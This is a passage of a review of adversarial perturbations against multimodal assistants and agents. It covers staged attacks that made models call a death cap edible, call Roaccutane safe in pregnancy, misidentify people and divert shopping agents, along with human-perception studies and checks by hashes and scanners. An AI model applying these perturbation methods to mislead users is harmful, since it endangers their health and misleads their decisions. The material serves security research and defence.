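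## Trials on deployed services and evidence of real misuse

Captioning tests show whether a model misdescribes a picture, but harm depends on what people ask about the picture and how much they trust the answer. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich therefore asked models whether an event had happened, who a person was, whether a medicine was safe and which watch to buy.

The researchers deliberately used old methods, reasoning that if a basic attack works, a better one should work at least as well. For each picture, they ran 15,000 steps of projected gradient descent against a group of public CLIP encoders, an approach that dates from 2016, and they usually limited the perturbation to 8/255. The six models were GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They also staged examples with the Grok assistant on X, with ChatGPT and with ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's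 browser agent.

### Borrowing an assistant's credibility

Zhang and colleagues call the threat "AI authority laundering". A stranger who recommends a mushroom has little credibility, but gains some if an assistant confirms the advice. The attack works only if the assistant is usually right, because nobody would act on the advice of one that was often wrong.

To plan an attack, the researchers first assume that the attacker can make the model interpret an image as any other picture, while people still see the original. The attacker then needs a picture for which the correct answer would be harmful if applied to the original. If the original shows a death cap, a photograph of oyster mushrooms works because the correct answer is that they are edible.

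Sometimes no image can make the attacker's desired answer an honest one. For example, if the attacker wants Grok to announce that Elon Musk has died and a user asks who died today, no image can make "Elon Musk" an honest answer, because Grok can look up the news. An attacker who also writes the question can avoid this problem. In a staged example, the visible picture was a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, altered so that Grok saw a photograph of Musk, and the question was "who is it?" Grok correctly named the man in the picture it had received, but a reader would connect the name with the headline.

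So an attack of this kind can change what the model identifies in a picture, but it doesn't change the model's other knowledge. Answers that the model can check without the picture should be harder to corrupt than answers that depend entirely on it.

### Historical photographs judged fake

In the first quantitative test, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks, the selection of prisoners at Auschwitz-Birkenau and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. The attack moved each picture's embedding towards that of the phrase "fake news". The researchers asked each model about each picture five times, for a total of 40 answers per model, and used GPT-4o-mini to classify them.

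| Model | Answers that called the event fake | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |

The paper claims that every model except Claude was wrong in most cases, which doesn't match the figure for Qwen. For seven of the eight pictures, every model gave the wrong verdict at least once in five tries.

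A bigger problem is that they report no results for the unaltered photographs. It would be surprising if Grok normally called the moon landing a fake 97.5% of the time, but we can't say how much of the error the attack caused for Claude and Qwen.

In some of the "fake" verdicts on historical photographs, the model may have detected the noise rather than mistaken the picture for fake news. When ChatGPT rejected the Apollo picture, it replied that the image appeared altered or synthetic, and the image had been altered. In another test, Zhang and colleagues showed models a portrait beside its altered copy and asked which one had been manipulated. The models chose correctly and pointed to visible noise.

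The outcome is equally bad for the user either way, since the assistant has dismissed a real event. But if noise is enough to trigger the verdict, the attacker may not need to compute a targeted perturbation. Altering the same photographs towards an unrelated target, such as a bowl of fruit, would have shown whether noise alone was enough.

Repeating a question five times also measures how consistent a model is on one picture more than how it would do on others, so the test effectively has eight cases, all of them famous.

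### Mistaken identities

The identity test is larger, with 90 pictures. Zhang and colleagues took one photograph of each of ten celebrities and altered it towards each of the other nine. They left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, which refuse to name people in photographs.

| Model | Named the intended wrong person | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
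| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The right-hand column has the same weakness as the test on historical photographs. The attack is counted as a success whenever a model doesn't recognise Deepika Padukone or declines to name her, and there is no figure for how often this happens with the original portraits. The middle column is stronger evidence, because a model would rarely mistake Taylor Swift for Jackie Chan without the attack.

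The models almost never named the intended person at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and they did so much more often at 16/255 than at 8/255. Swaps between two people of the same gender worked better than swaps across genders, and man-to-woman swaps succeeded only 23% of the time. Zhang and colleagues warn that the groups are small and that pose, composition and skin tone could explain such differences.

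Two examples with news articles show how a false identity might do damage. In the first, researchers altered a screenshot of a report about a drug-dealing arrest so that it matched a photograph of Musk, then asked who the article was about. Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each named Musk in all five attempts. GPT 5.4 and Claude declined to name anyone, while Gemini and Llama named neither Musk nor the real subject. The second article reported the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki and gave his name in the headline. Every model except Llama named Musk on every attempt, including the two that had declined before.

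The refusals weaken the claim that safety training is irrelevant. A policy of not naming people does not improve the model's perception, but it blocked the attack on the first article by keeping the model from using what it had misperceived. The policy failed on the second article, perhaps because an obituary seemed harmless.

Searching the web for a picture may not help either. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump, and Zhang and colleagues report that even a screenshot of an altered picture can mislead such a search. An assistant that checks a face this way could get the same wrong name back, which would seem to confirm its mistake.

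### Medicines and shopping

Roaccutane is an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of its box so that models would mistake it for Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women, then asked six models whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy. Five of them said it was safe in all five attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Roaccutane and gave a warning. The missing control matters less here, because a model that recognised the medicine would be unlikely to call it safe. However, the test used only one photograph and needed a perturbation budget of 32/255.

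The shopping examples include a control, in which every model was shown a $50 watch beside a $440 Casio G-Shock and recommended the G-Shock. After the researchers altered the cheap watch's picture so that it resembled a $10,000 Rolex to the encoders, every model recommended the cheap watch. A seller could also use this method to damage a rival. All six models initially recommended a $400 Apple Watch over a $280 Samsung. The researchers then altered the Apple Watch's picture to match a toy watch made of candy, with a perturbation of only 4/255. According to the main text, most of the models changed their recommendation, but according to a caption in the same paper, all of them did.

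Researchers also tested the attack on ChatGPT Atlas. In a screenshot of Amazon's search results for smart watches, they replaced one product's picture with an altered photograph of a candy watch, and Atlas recommended that product as "more premium" than its competitors. They didn't place a listing on Amazon, so the test doesn't show whether the altered picture would still mislead Atlas after Amazon had processed it.

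In further tests, altered pictures got past several automated content filters in most attempts.

### Where the attacks failed

Printed words were the most consistent obstacle. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph inside a news article, the attack failed on every model, so they had to alter the whole screenshot, including the text. Even then, the answer depended on the wording of the question. When asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline, searched the web for the full article and named the right person. The names on the medicine boxes probably caused the same difficulty, which would explain the larger perturbation budget for those pictures.

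Long replies also exposed the deception. In one case, the researchers altered a photograph of Tylenol, a common painkiller, to match Roaccutane. Grok 4.2 answered that the medicine was unsafe in pregnancy, but its explanation named Roaccutane, which a user holding a box of Tylenol would probably find odd. Asking for a one-sentence answer removed this clue. Similarly, when Grok chose a worn-out pair of shoes over a new pair, it praised their Air Jordan styling, although the shoes carried no brand.

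Zhang and colleagues chose the originals and targets by hand, deciding which celebrities, events and products to include after learning which sorts of picture work. They argue that they didn't cherry-pick, and the larger tests support this, since the paper reports every pairing in them. But because the images were hand-picked, the rates don't estimate how the attack would fare on a picture drawn at random from the web.

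They also describe their rates as strict lower bounds, because a real attacker can keep trying until a version works. If attempts failed independently, ten tries at Gemini's 22% would give a 92% chance of at least one success. In practice, attempts would tend to fail together because some faces and targets are harder. A determined attacker would surely beat the single-attempt rates, but they can't be called strict lower bounds, because a person picked the cases and two of the main tests have no control.

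Zhang and colleagues reported the weakness to xAI, which runs Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing. They had received no reply when the paper appeared in May.

### Agents that act on a picture

In all these examples a person would still have to act on the answer. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested agents that act by themselves, in a controlled environment with a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. The attacker is an ordinary seller or forum member who can change only their own listing or post. They try to divert the agent from the user's task, for example by getting it to put their product in the basket, leave a comment or report the wrong colour for an item.

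They built 200 such tasks. With image access, the attacker could alter one picture by at most 16/256 per pixel value, and this picture filled less than 5% of the screenshot that the agent received. With text access, the attacker could instead add a piece of writing to the listing. These are the results for agents running on GPT-4o:

| What the attacker changed | How the agent got its information | Attacker's goal reached |
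|---|---|---|
| Text in the listing | Page text and screenshot | 40% |
| One picture | Screenshot, with captions from a small open model | 31% |
| One picture | Screenshot, with captions GPT-4o wrote | 19% |
| One picture | Screenshot only | 10% |

In the second row, the attack went through a captioning model, which developers add to help the agent understand pages with many images. This captioner's weights were public, so the attacker could use its gradients. In 92% of cases the caption carried the attacker's message, and GPT-4o received it as text. The older GPT-4V was more likely to follow such captions, and the attack succeeded on it 67% of the time. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources.

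Without the open captioner, the attacker had to compute the change on public CLIP encoders and hope that it transferred. The change also had to work on a small picture within a large page. In a separate simulation, the attack succeeded 13% of the time when the picture was small relative to the screenshot (a ratio of 128 to 2,048) and nearby text described the original, and 55% of the time with a larger picture (256 to 512) and no such text. This is consistent with the Zurich group's difficulty with printed words and suggests that an agent may be easier to mislead on a phone, where one product can fill the screen, than on a desktop page.

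Wu and colleagues added an evaluator, a second model that reviews the agent's actions and can order another attempt. With accurate captions, the evaluator reduced the attack's success from 31% to 25%. With the corrupted captions, success rose to 36%, because the evaluator approved more of the diverted actions and sometimes ordered a retry that led a correctly behaving agent to do the wrong thing. For an agent that compares several possible actions before choosing one, success was 26% with accurate captions and 38% with corrupted ones. The tests covered 200 tasks, so differences of five to seven points could be partly chance, but they went in the same directions for both designs.

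The captioner attack almost never succeeded when GPT-4o described each picture separately and prioritized its own description over the supplied caption. However, the attack through CLIP had corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions, so an attacker who knew about the check could target that description instead.

These rates apply once an agent has reached the altered picture. Wu and colleagues started each task on the relevant page and kept only tasks that an agent could complete without interference. The models are also from 2024, so the percentages will probably become outdated sooner than the comparison between attacks. Plain text in a listing diverted the agent four times as often as a computed perturbation that had to transfer, and it took far less effort.

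### What spammers used

Criminals have little reason to compute gradients for an attack if a sentence of text gets the same result. One large field study examined how people try to mislead image classifiers in practice.

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected about four million images from popular posts on two Chinese platforms, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblog Sina Weibo. They were looking for sexual images that advertisers had disguised to get past automatic filters, usually to promote pornographic apps and websites. Their detection tool flagged 4,353 images, and more than a third of these passed all four filters in the study, which came from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai.

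Advertisers disguised the images crudely, adding visible noise to 49%, covering parts of 35%, rotating 25% and blurring 19%, often combining several of these methods. They didn't need subtle changes because the intended customers could still see what the pictures showed and didn't mind the noise.

Yuan and colleagues then searched the images for any that got past every filter with changes too slight to notice, and found none. To test whether their tool would have missed such images, they made 200 using a gradient method against Yahoo's filter. The filter passed all 200, and the tool caught 196. This kind of test, which few searches for misuse include, makes the negative result much more convincing. The researchers conclude that the advertisers probably worked from a fixed set of tricks.

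The study describes the habits of a fairly small number of spam operations on two platforms in 2018, several years before assistants that answer questions about photographs came into wide use. The five largest campaigns account for 2,522 of the images, or 58%, and most of the images in the largest were versions of a single picture. The spammers also wanted a filter to miss what people could see, whereas the death cap attack works only if people notice nothing odd.

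### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that plenty of real-world evidence suggests attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defences against computed perturbations. The paper grew out of a 2022 seminar, which they recall opened with a survey of practitioners under the title "Why do so?"

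*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) questions how the usual laboratory test applies to vision systems in actual use. That test counts how many altered images a model still classifies correctly. The paper also notes that attackers have other methods.

These papers differ over whether attackers bother with optimisation when changing a logo or a layout might be enough. None of them denies that people attack machine learning. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (not the Yuan cited elsewhere) cite analyses of real phishing pages as evidence that such pages evade learned detectors.

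Four years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, the software that watches a network for break-ins. The reasons it gives are that attackers don't have the detector's weights, can't send it test queries, and can't freely adjust the features of network traffic because those features depend on one another.

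Those reasons hold for network traffic but mostly don't apply to chatbots. Anyone can send a picture to ChatGPT and read the answer, and an attacker can change pixel values almost independently of one another. The weights of closed models are secret, but the transfer experiments show that public encoders are often a good enough substitute.

Zhang and colleagues argue that when the target is an assistant, the user looks at the same photograph as the model and must see nothing that would make them doubt the reply. They accept earlier critics' point that a sticker or an unusual picture is often enough if the aim is only to confuse a machine.

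This is convincing for the mushroom, because an unaltered photograph of a death cap would get a warning and a photograph of oyster mushrooms would not mislead anyone about the death caps in the wood. It is less convincing for shopping. A dishonest seller can write false claims in the listing, buy reviews or use a better photograph, and the agent experiments suggest that added text works well. The perturbed picture does give the seller deniability, because an inspector who opens the listing finds an ordinary photograph of the actual product. Deniability would matter more if shops became better at catching planted text.

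Attacks also take less effort than they did in 2019, because the encoders and the method are public, and one success can reach many readers. This weakens the argument that attacks are too much trouble, but it doesn't show that anyone has made the effort.

### Why missing reports prove little

Official records are of limited help in identifying real misuse. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, has issued an advisory on this class of attack and writes that it is unaware of a specific practical solution. Its examples include false transcripts, mistaken faces and a Tesla that changed lanes because of stickers on the road, though the Tesla case took place on a closed course. An advisory records that a weakness exists, without implying that it has harmed anyone. Incident databases can also mix weaknesses with actual harm, as the OECD's entry on AudioHijack did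 when it listed a laboratory result.

Researchers' remarks suggest a lack of known cases. In 2019 Yuan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found evidence of near-invisible attacks on image classifiers in real life. In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues discussed what platforms should do "if attacks such as the ones we present here start appearing in the wild", which implies they knew of none.

The weight such remarks deserve depends on how likely a real case would be to be discovered. Someone who received bad advice about a mushroom would have an ordinary-looking photograph and a wrong answer, and assistants give wrong answers without any attack. To establish the cause, an investigator would need the exact file, preferably the unaltered original as well, and a reason to suspect the picture.

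Suppose, purely for illustration, that people recognise one in 100 real attacks. If there were 50 attacks, the chance that all of them went unrecognised would be 61% (0.99⁵⁰). With 300 attacks, it would be 5%. At any low detection rate, a lack of reports is evidence against widespread use but only very weak evidence against scattered use. It is also not evidence that scattered use occurs.

The companies that run the assistants are best placed to find out, since they receive both the pictures and the questions. They could follow the 2019 study by searching a large sample of uploads and planting altered pictures of their own to measure how many the search misses.

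## Whether people notice: perception experiments and quality measures

Researchers often treat a small perturbation budget as enough to keep an altered photograph looking ordinary, but visibility depends on much else.

### What the budget leaves out

Texture hides small changes. Neighbouring pixels in foliage may already differ by 50 brightness steps, so a change of 8 steps is hard to see there, though it would show up as grain in a clear sky. A small change can also look larger in a dark region, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

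The size of the picture on the screen also affects whether people notice a perturbation. A picture 224 pixels wide, shown 15 centimetres wide to someone sitting 61 centimetres away, has about 16 pixels per degree of the viewer's field of vision. As a 3-centimetre thumbnail on a phone held at 30 centimetres, it has about 39, so any grain is roughly two and a half times finer and harder to see. The viewer can undo this by zooming in.

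Some researchers use SSIM and LPIPS to measure how similar a perturbed picture is to the original. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and gives 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures, and gives 0 for identical ones. *RAID* (2025), a set of perturbed pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, has an average SSIM of 0.85 when the perturbation limit is 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. The average LPIPS rises from 0.09 to 0.24 and then 0.40. Both scores are computed from the files alone, and neither comes with a threshold for when people stop noticing a change. *RAID* therefore does not claim that its perturbations are imperceptible, even at 8/255.

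Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich also acknowledge that their changes to the death cap and other pictures are "not fully imperceptible". They write that even at 4/255 or 8/255, attacks on CLIP encoders tend to leave features that people can make out in high-resolution pictures. They suspect that this partly explains why the perturbations transfer so well. If they are right, attackers face a trade-off, because the patterns that transfer to other models are also the ones people are more likely to see. However, Zhang and colleagues did nothing to hide their changes beyond capping their size, and a more careful attacker could probably make them harder to see.

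### Can people spot an altered picture?

Most experiments warn viewers about the perturbations first. For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) recruited 330 people online, showed them examples of perturbed images, and then gave each person 50 pictures with perturbation budgets from 0 to 8/255. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations but caught those of 4/255 and 8/255 fairly consistently. Someone scrolling past the same pictures without a warning would presumably catch fewer.

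Two other studies seem to disagree about how often people notice perturbations at larger budgets. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which perturbs photographs to stop image generators from imitating them, reports that volunteers correctly identified the altered face 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. When Zhao and colleagues mixed altered pictures with unaltered ones and told viewers to look for changes, the viewers flagged 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

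Part of the gap probably comes from the different tasks. If the volunteers in the face study were choosing between two pictures, about half of their guesses would have been right by chance. On that assumption, 60.8% correct means they saw the difference about 22% of the time (22% plus half of the remaining 78%), and 88.3% means about 77%. The two studies then roughly agree at 8/255 but still differ at 16/255. Smooth skin may show grain more readily than an average photograph. The attack method also matters, since Zhao and colleagues found that detection varied widely between methods with the same budget.

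A detection rate should be compared with the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered pictures that viewers flag. If viewers flag 27% of altered pictures and 5% of unaltered ones, they are noticing some of the alterations, but if the second figure is 25%, they are mostly guessing.

Where the attacker puts the change can matter more than its size. *IAP* (2025) tested patches, which alter only one region of a picture, on 28 people with a background in machine learning. Each person saw 20 pairs of an altered and an unaltered picture, and could answer that both looked clean. They identified the altered picture in 94.5% of pairs when it came from an ordinary patch attack, but in only 4.2% when the attack had chosen the patch's location and colours to make it hard to see. Most of these people already knew about adversarial examples, so a lack of expertise can't explain the misses. But a patch is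 easier to hide than noise spread over the whole picture, so the 4.2% is weak evidence about the attacks on chatbots described above.

### From noticing to suspecting

Outside an experiment, someone who notices grain in a photograph may blame a cheap camera or heavy compression. Participants in all the experiments above were told that some pictures were altered, or at least asked which ones were, so the results show how well people notice alterations when they already suspect them. That suspicion can grow during the test, and *IAP* attributes a few answers of "both adversarial" to wariness built up over repeated comparisons.

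A chatbot's answer may make people suspicious before the picture does, as Grok's mention of Roaccutane might have done in the Tylenol example. But a confident and plausible answer could stop them from looking at the picture at all. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack can succeed even if attentive users detect it, because misinformation needs to fool only some of its readers. That seems right for a public post, but less so for a scam aimed at one person.

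None of these experiments show people an altered picture together with a model's mistaken answer, which is how they would encounter the attack. *When AI Persuades* (2026) comes closest. Its participants rate how much they trust an AI system that either gives a correct answer with a valid explanation or justifies a wrong answer using the same template. The experiment manipulates features of the explanation, such as its framing. An experiment on perturbations could use the same design, pairing the wrong answer with an altered photograph and the right answer with an untouched one, then asking participants what they thought of the picture.

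### Do perturbations influence people directly?

A perturbation can also affect what people see without their noticing it. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut short further processing. The participants then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The researchers computed the perturbations on ten image classifiers, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye, and used a budget of 32/255 so that the changes were large enough to notice.

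As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, so the noise was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture. On pictures of pets, 29 of 35 people were less accurate with the perturbed version than with the unaltered one, and 22 of 35 were less accurate with it than with the upside-down control.

The same team and several new colleagues later gave effect sizes for what appears to be the same experiment. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), the error rate is 4 to 9 percentage points higher for perturbed pictures than for the control (Cohen's d = 0.66, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation).

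More errors could just mean that the perturbation hid useful details. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed pictures for which both labels were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. People chose the attack's target label more often than chance. The effect was significant in quick answers but not in slow ones.

The perturbations generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with about 50 people and no time limit. Participants made errors on 13.5% of perturbed pictures and 8.9% of controls. The researchers concede that hidden details may account for some of this difference.

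Their main experiments used smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, with about 390 people in each. In one, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". With no time limit, they chose the more cat-like omelette or, in other blocks, the more truck-like one. Neither answer was correct, so even a very weak influence could tip the choice.

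At a perturbation budget of only 2/255, people made the choice predicted from the attack 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (d = 0.18). A neural network not used to compute the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. People's bias grew with the budget and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points across all four budgets. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that it depended on conspicuous changes, such as texture painted into a sky.

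The effect is real but small, at two extra choices in every hundred on a question designed to bring it out. When people had to say what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16/255. So a perturbed death cap would still look like a death cap to someone who knew the species. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that perturbations could make a politician's photograph seem more or less trustworthy to a large audience, but they tested only object categories, so their results don't show that the effect extends to trust.

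People judged perturbations made with self-attention networks to be more like the target (d = 0.91) than those made with convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. Many encoders in vision-language models, including SigLIP, are self-attention networks, so perturbations made to attack them may have more visible structure than the noise in older studies.

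Researchers disagree about how much people share a machine's errors on stranger images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could anticipate how a machine would label images ranging from television static to altered photographs. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that the agreement was weak, came mostly from educated guesses based on colour and the few labels on offer, and fell almost to chance with better controls. The incorrect answer choices in any such test are therefore worth checking closely, but the omelette experiment largely avoids the problem by asking different questions about the same pair of pictures.

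### Hiding one sound behind another

Attackers can hide changes to audio through masking, a well-understood effect in which a loud tone makes a quieter one at a similar pitch inaudible. A listener may easily hear a soft tone at 1,100 hertz in a silent room, but not when a much louder tone plays at 1,000 hertz. Software can use the loud parts of a recording to estimate how loud an added sound must be for anyone to hear it, in each frequency band and at each moment. In 2019, Yao Qin's group made perturbations that stayed below that threshold.

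A defender can also estimate the threshold below which people can't hear a sound. Suppose the threshold is 50 decibels in a band where the recording has little energy, and the attacker has added a signal at 45 decibels. A filter that removes everything below the threshold deletes the perturbation without changing what the listener hears. To get past the filter, the perturbation has to rise above 50 decibels, where people may notice it. Chen and colleagues left masking out of their comparison for this reason, citing Dompteur, a defence that Thorsten Eisenhofer's group published in 2021. The filter only protects models whose operators install it.

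### AudioHijack's quality scores

AudioHijack disguises its changes as the echo of a room. Chen and colleagues compared it with two attacks that add noise to the recording, using 15 recordings, five of them speech. These are the averages for speech:

| Type of change | Signal-to-noise ratio | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise, each value capped | 9.87 dB | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Added noise, total size penalised | 22.15 dB | 2.23 | 0.90 |
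| AudioHijack's echo | 29.27 dB | 3.16 | 0.92 |

PESQ predicts how listeners would rate a recording's quality compared with a reference. A perfect copy scores about 4.5, and a score near 3 corresponds roughly to "fair". STOI estimates intelligibility, with a maximum score of 1. At 29.27 decibels, the measured change has about 1/845 of the recording's power, or 1/29 of its amplitude.

AudioHijack scores best on all three measures, but its PESQ of 3.16 is well below the score of a perfect copy. Taken at face value, that score implies that listeners comparing the two recordings would hear some loss of quality.

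AudioHijack's figures are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues chose a reference recording that already had an echo. If the echo alone differed from the original by a tenth of the recording's power, the signal-to-noise ratio measured against the original would be only about 10 decibels, even though the part the attack computed would remain at 29. The published scores measure how closely the result resembles the reference with its echo, but not how noticeable that echo is.

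The choice is defensible for a stranger's podcast, because the listener never hears the original and many real recordings have an echo. It is harder to defend for a colleague's familiar voice in a meeting, or when the attacker alters 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip, so that the speaker seems to move into another room and back. AudioHijack also computes a separate echo for each stretch of about 0.2 seconds and smooths the joins. The echo in a real room does not change five times a second, but it is not yet known whether people can hear these changes.

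Chen and colleagues state that no human subjects took part in their experiments, though they published samples for people to judge for themselves. "Imperceptible" in their title is therefore a prediction from quality scores, and press coverage made a stronger claim by describing "inaudible sounds".

### What a sound test would need

A convincing test needs untouched files among the altered ones, and participants who don't know which condition they are in. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a design that also includes pictures with ordinary random noise, to separate the effect of a computed pattern from the effect of noise in general. No participant sees two perturbed versions of the same picture, and each can answer "cannot tell", which separates lucky guesses from recognition. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such studies, adds six attention checks and excludes anyone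 who fails two or more. For AudioHijack, the test would need three versions of every recording: the original, a copy with a natural echo and the altered one. Comparing the altered version with the echo copy isolates the computed change, while comparing it with the original captures everything the attacker did.

Perception experiments should use the devices people normally use. In the user study for *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants sat in one room and saw each picture for two seconds on a 27-inch monitor, then rated its flaws from 1 to 5. These fixed conditions make the ratings comparable, but someone looking at a picture on a phone can zoom in and take as long as they like. Audio experiments should likewise play recordings through phone speakers, earbuds and video calls, which differ in how much of an echo they let through.

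Participants should also not be warned that anything is wrong. Researchers could give them an ordinary task, such as deciding whether to follow an assistant's advice about a photograph, and ask only afterwards whether anything seemed odd. Asking alerts them, so each person can give only one unwarned answer, and the study needs many people. Even if none of 300 participants noticed anything, the true rate of noticing could be as high as about 1%.

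## What hashes, signatures and file scanners check

Most of the automatic checks that websites run on uploaded files test a file's bytes or its recorded history, so a perturbed photograph can pass them all and still mislead a model. Some checks help, mainly when the checker has a trustworthy original to compare the file with.

### Cryptographic hashes

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Identical files always have the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files that share one. If a news agency publishes the hash of a photograph, anyone can hash their own copy and check whether it is identical to the agency's file.

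Changing even one bit of a file produces an unrelated SHA-256 hash. Each of the hash's 256 bits flips with a probability of about one half, so on average 128 change, and the number is seldom below 112 or above 144. For example, a text file containing only the letter "b" and one containing only "c" differ in a single bit, but their hashes differ in 120 bits.

A hash comparison needs a reference hash, though, and most uploads don't have one. Someone who photographs a death cap mushroom, perturbs the picture and posts it has created a new file. Its hash matches nothing on record, which is also true of ordinary new photographs.

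A mismatch with a reference file is weak evidence of tampering. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that any re-encoding, recompression or format conversion breaks the match, even when the picture looks the same. Suppose 10,000 copies of the Apollo 11 photograph circulate online, websites have recompressed 9,900 of them and an attacker has perturbed one of the others. Comparing every copy with NASA's original file would flag 9,901 copies without showing which one the attacker changed.

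### Format checks and malware scanners

A format validator tests whether a file has the structure required by its type. For example, a PNG file starts with eight fixed bytes and stores its data in chunks, each with a stated length and a checksum. If a chunk is too short or its checksum is wrong, the validator rejects the file. This catches damaged files and some files built to exploit decoder flaws.

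A perturbed photograph has no such faults. The program that saves it writes new lengths and checksums that match the altered data. The pixel values are also allowed, since a red value of 128 is as valid as one of 120.

Malware scanners search files for patterns taken from known malicious code. Many also look for suspicious structures, such as a program hidden after the image data, but a perturbation adds neither such patterns nor such structures.

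Adding known perturbations to a scanner's list would rarely help, because most attackers compute a new pattern for each picture. Universal perturbations are better candidates because the same pattern works on many files. Ziv and colleagues, for example, made one sound for each command and added it to many people's speech. But the bytes of each altered recording still differ, so a scanner would have to detect a faint known pattern underneath unknown speech, which is much harder than matching bytes.

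Some services decode each upload and save the picture as a new file to remove hidden code. The perturbation is in the pixels, so it survives unless compression weakens it.

### Perceptual hashes

Perceptual hashes give similar pictures similar fingerprints. Services use them to recognise copies of known pictures, such as illegal images, even after somebody has resized or recompressed them. Software compares two hashes by counting the bits that differ, which is called the Hamming distance, and the service sets the maximum distance that counts as a match.

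*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) lists the difference hash, or dHash, among several simple methods. Software converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to a grid 9 cells wide and 8 cells high. It then compares each cell with its neighbour on the right and records a 1 if the left cell is brighter and a 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a 64-bit hash.

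If the picture is 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, each cell averages about 14,560 of them. Suppose every pixel goes up or down by 8 levels, independently and at random. Most of these changes cancel within a cell, and what remains is typically

8 ÷ √14,560 ≈ 0.07 levels

The difference between two neighbouring cells shifts by about 0.09 levels, so a bit flips only if the two cells were already almost equally bright. If the differences between neighbours in the original are spread evenly from −40 to +40 levels, about one bit flips in every 17 pictures on average. The same noise changes about half the bits of the picture's SHA-256 hash.

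In real perturbations, neighbouring pixels can change together to form recognisable shapes, so the changes aren't independent noise. At the extreme, every pixel in a cell changes in the same direction and the cell's brightness shifts by the full 8 levels. The next table uses the same spread of brightness differences and assumes that neighbouring cells shift in opposite directions, regardless of which was brighter.

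| Shift of each cell | Average number of bits flipped, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| 1 level | 1.6 |
| 4 levels | 6.4 |
| 8 levels | 12.8 |

If a service treats two hashes as a match when they differ by up to 10 bits, only the 8-level shift would usually prevent a match. The shift would have to be uniform within blocks about 114 pixels wide and 128 high, which are much larger than the patches an encoder works on. Most perturbed photographs therefore probably still match their originals.

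Pictures with plain backgrounds may behave differently. In a product photograph on pure white, many neighbouring cells are equal, so a tiny change can make one brighter than the next. Software that rounds each cell to a whole brightness level before comparing prevents most of these changes from affecting the comparison.

These estimates still need a direct test. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) reviews several experiments on how much hashes change when images are altered. One applied filters, noise and scaling to 800 images and found that the simplest hash, which only records whether each cell is brighter than average, typically changed least. Another tested resizing, rotation, added borders and the processing that social networks apply on 1,480 images. A third, on more than a million images, attacked the hashes themselves. None of the three was designed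 to measure how much a hash changes when someone perturbs an image to mislead a separate model.

Attackers can also target a perceptual hash directly, either to avoid a match or to create a false one.

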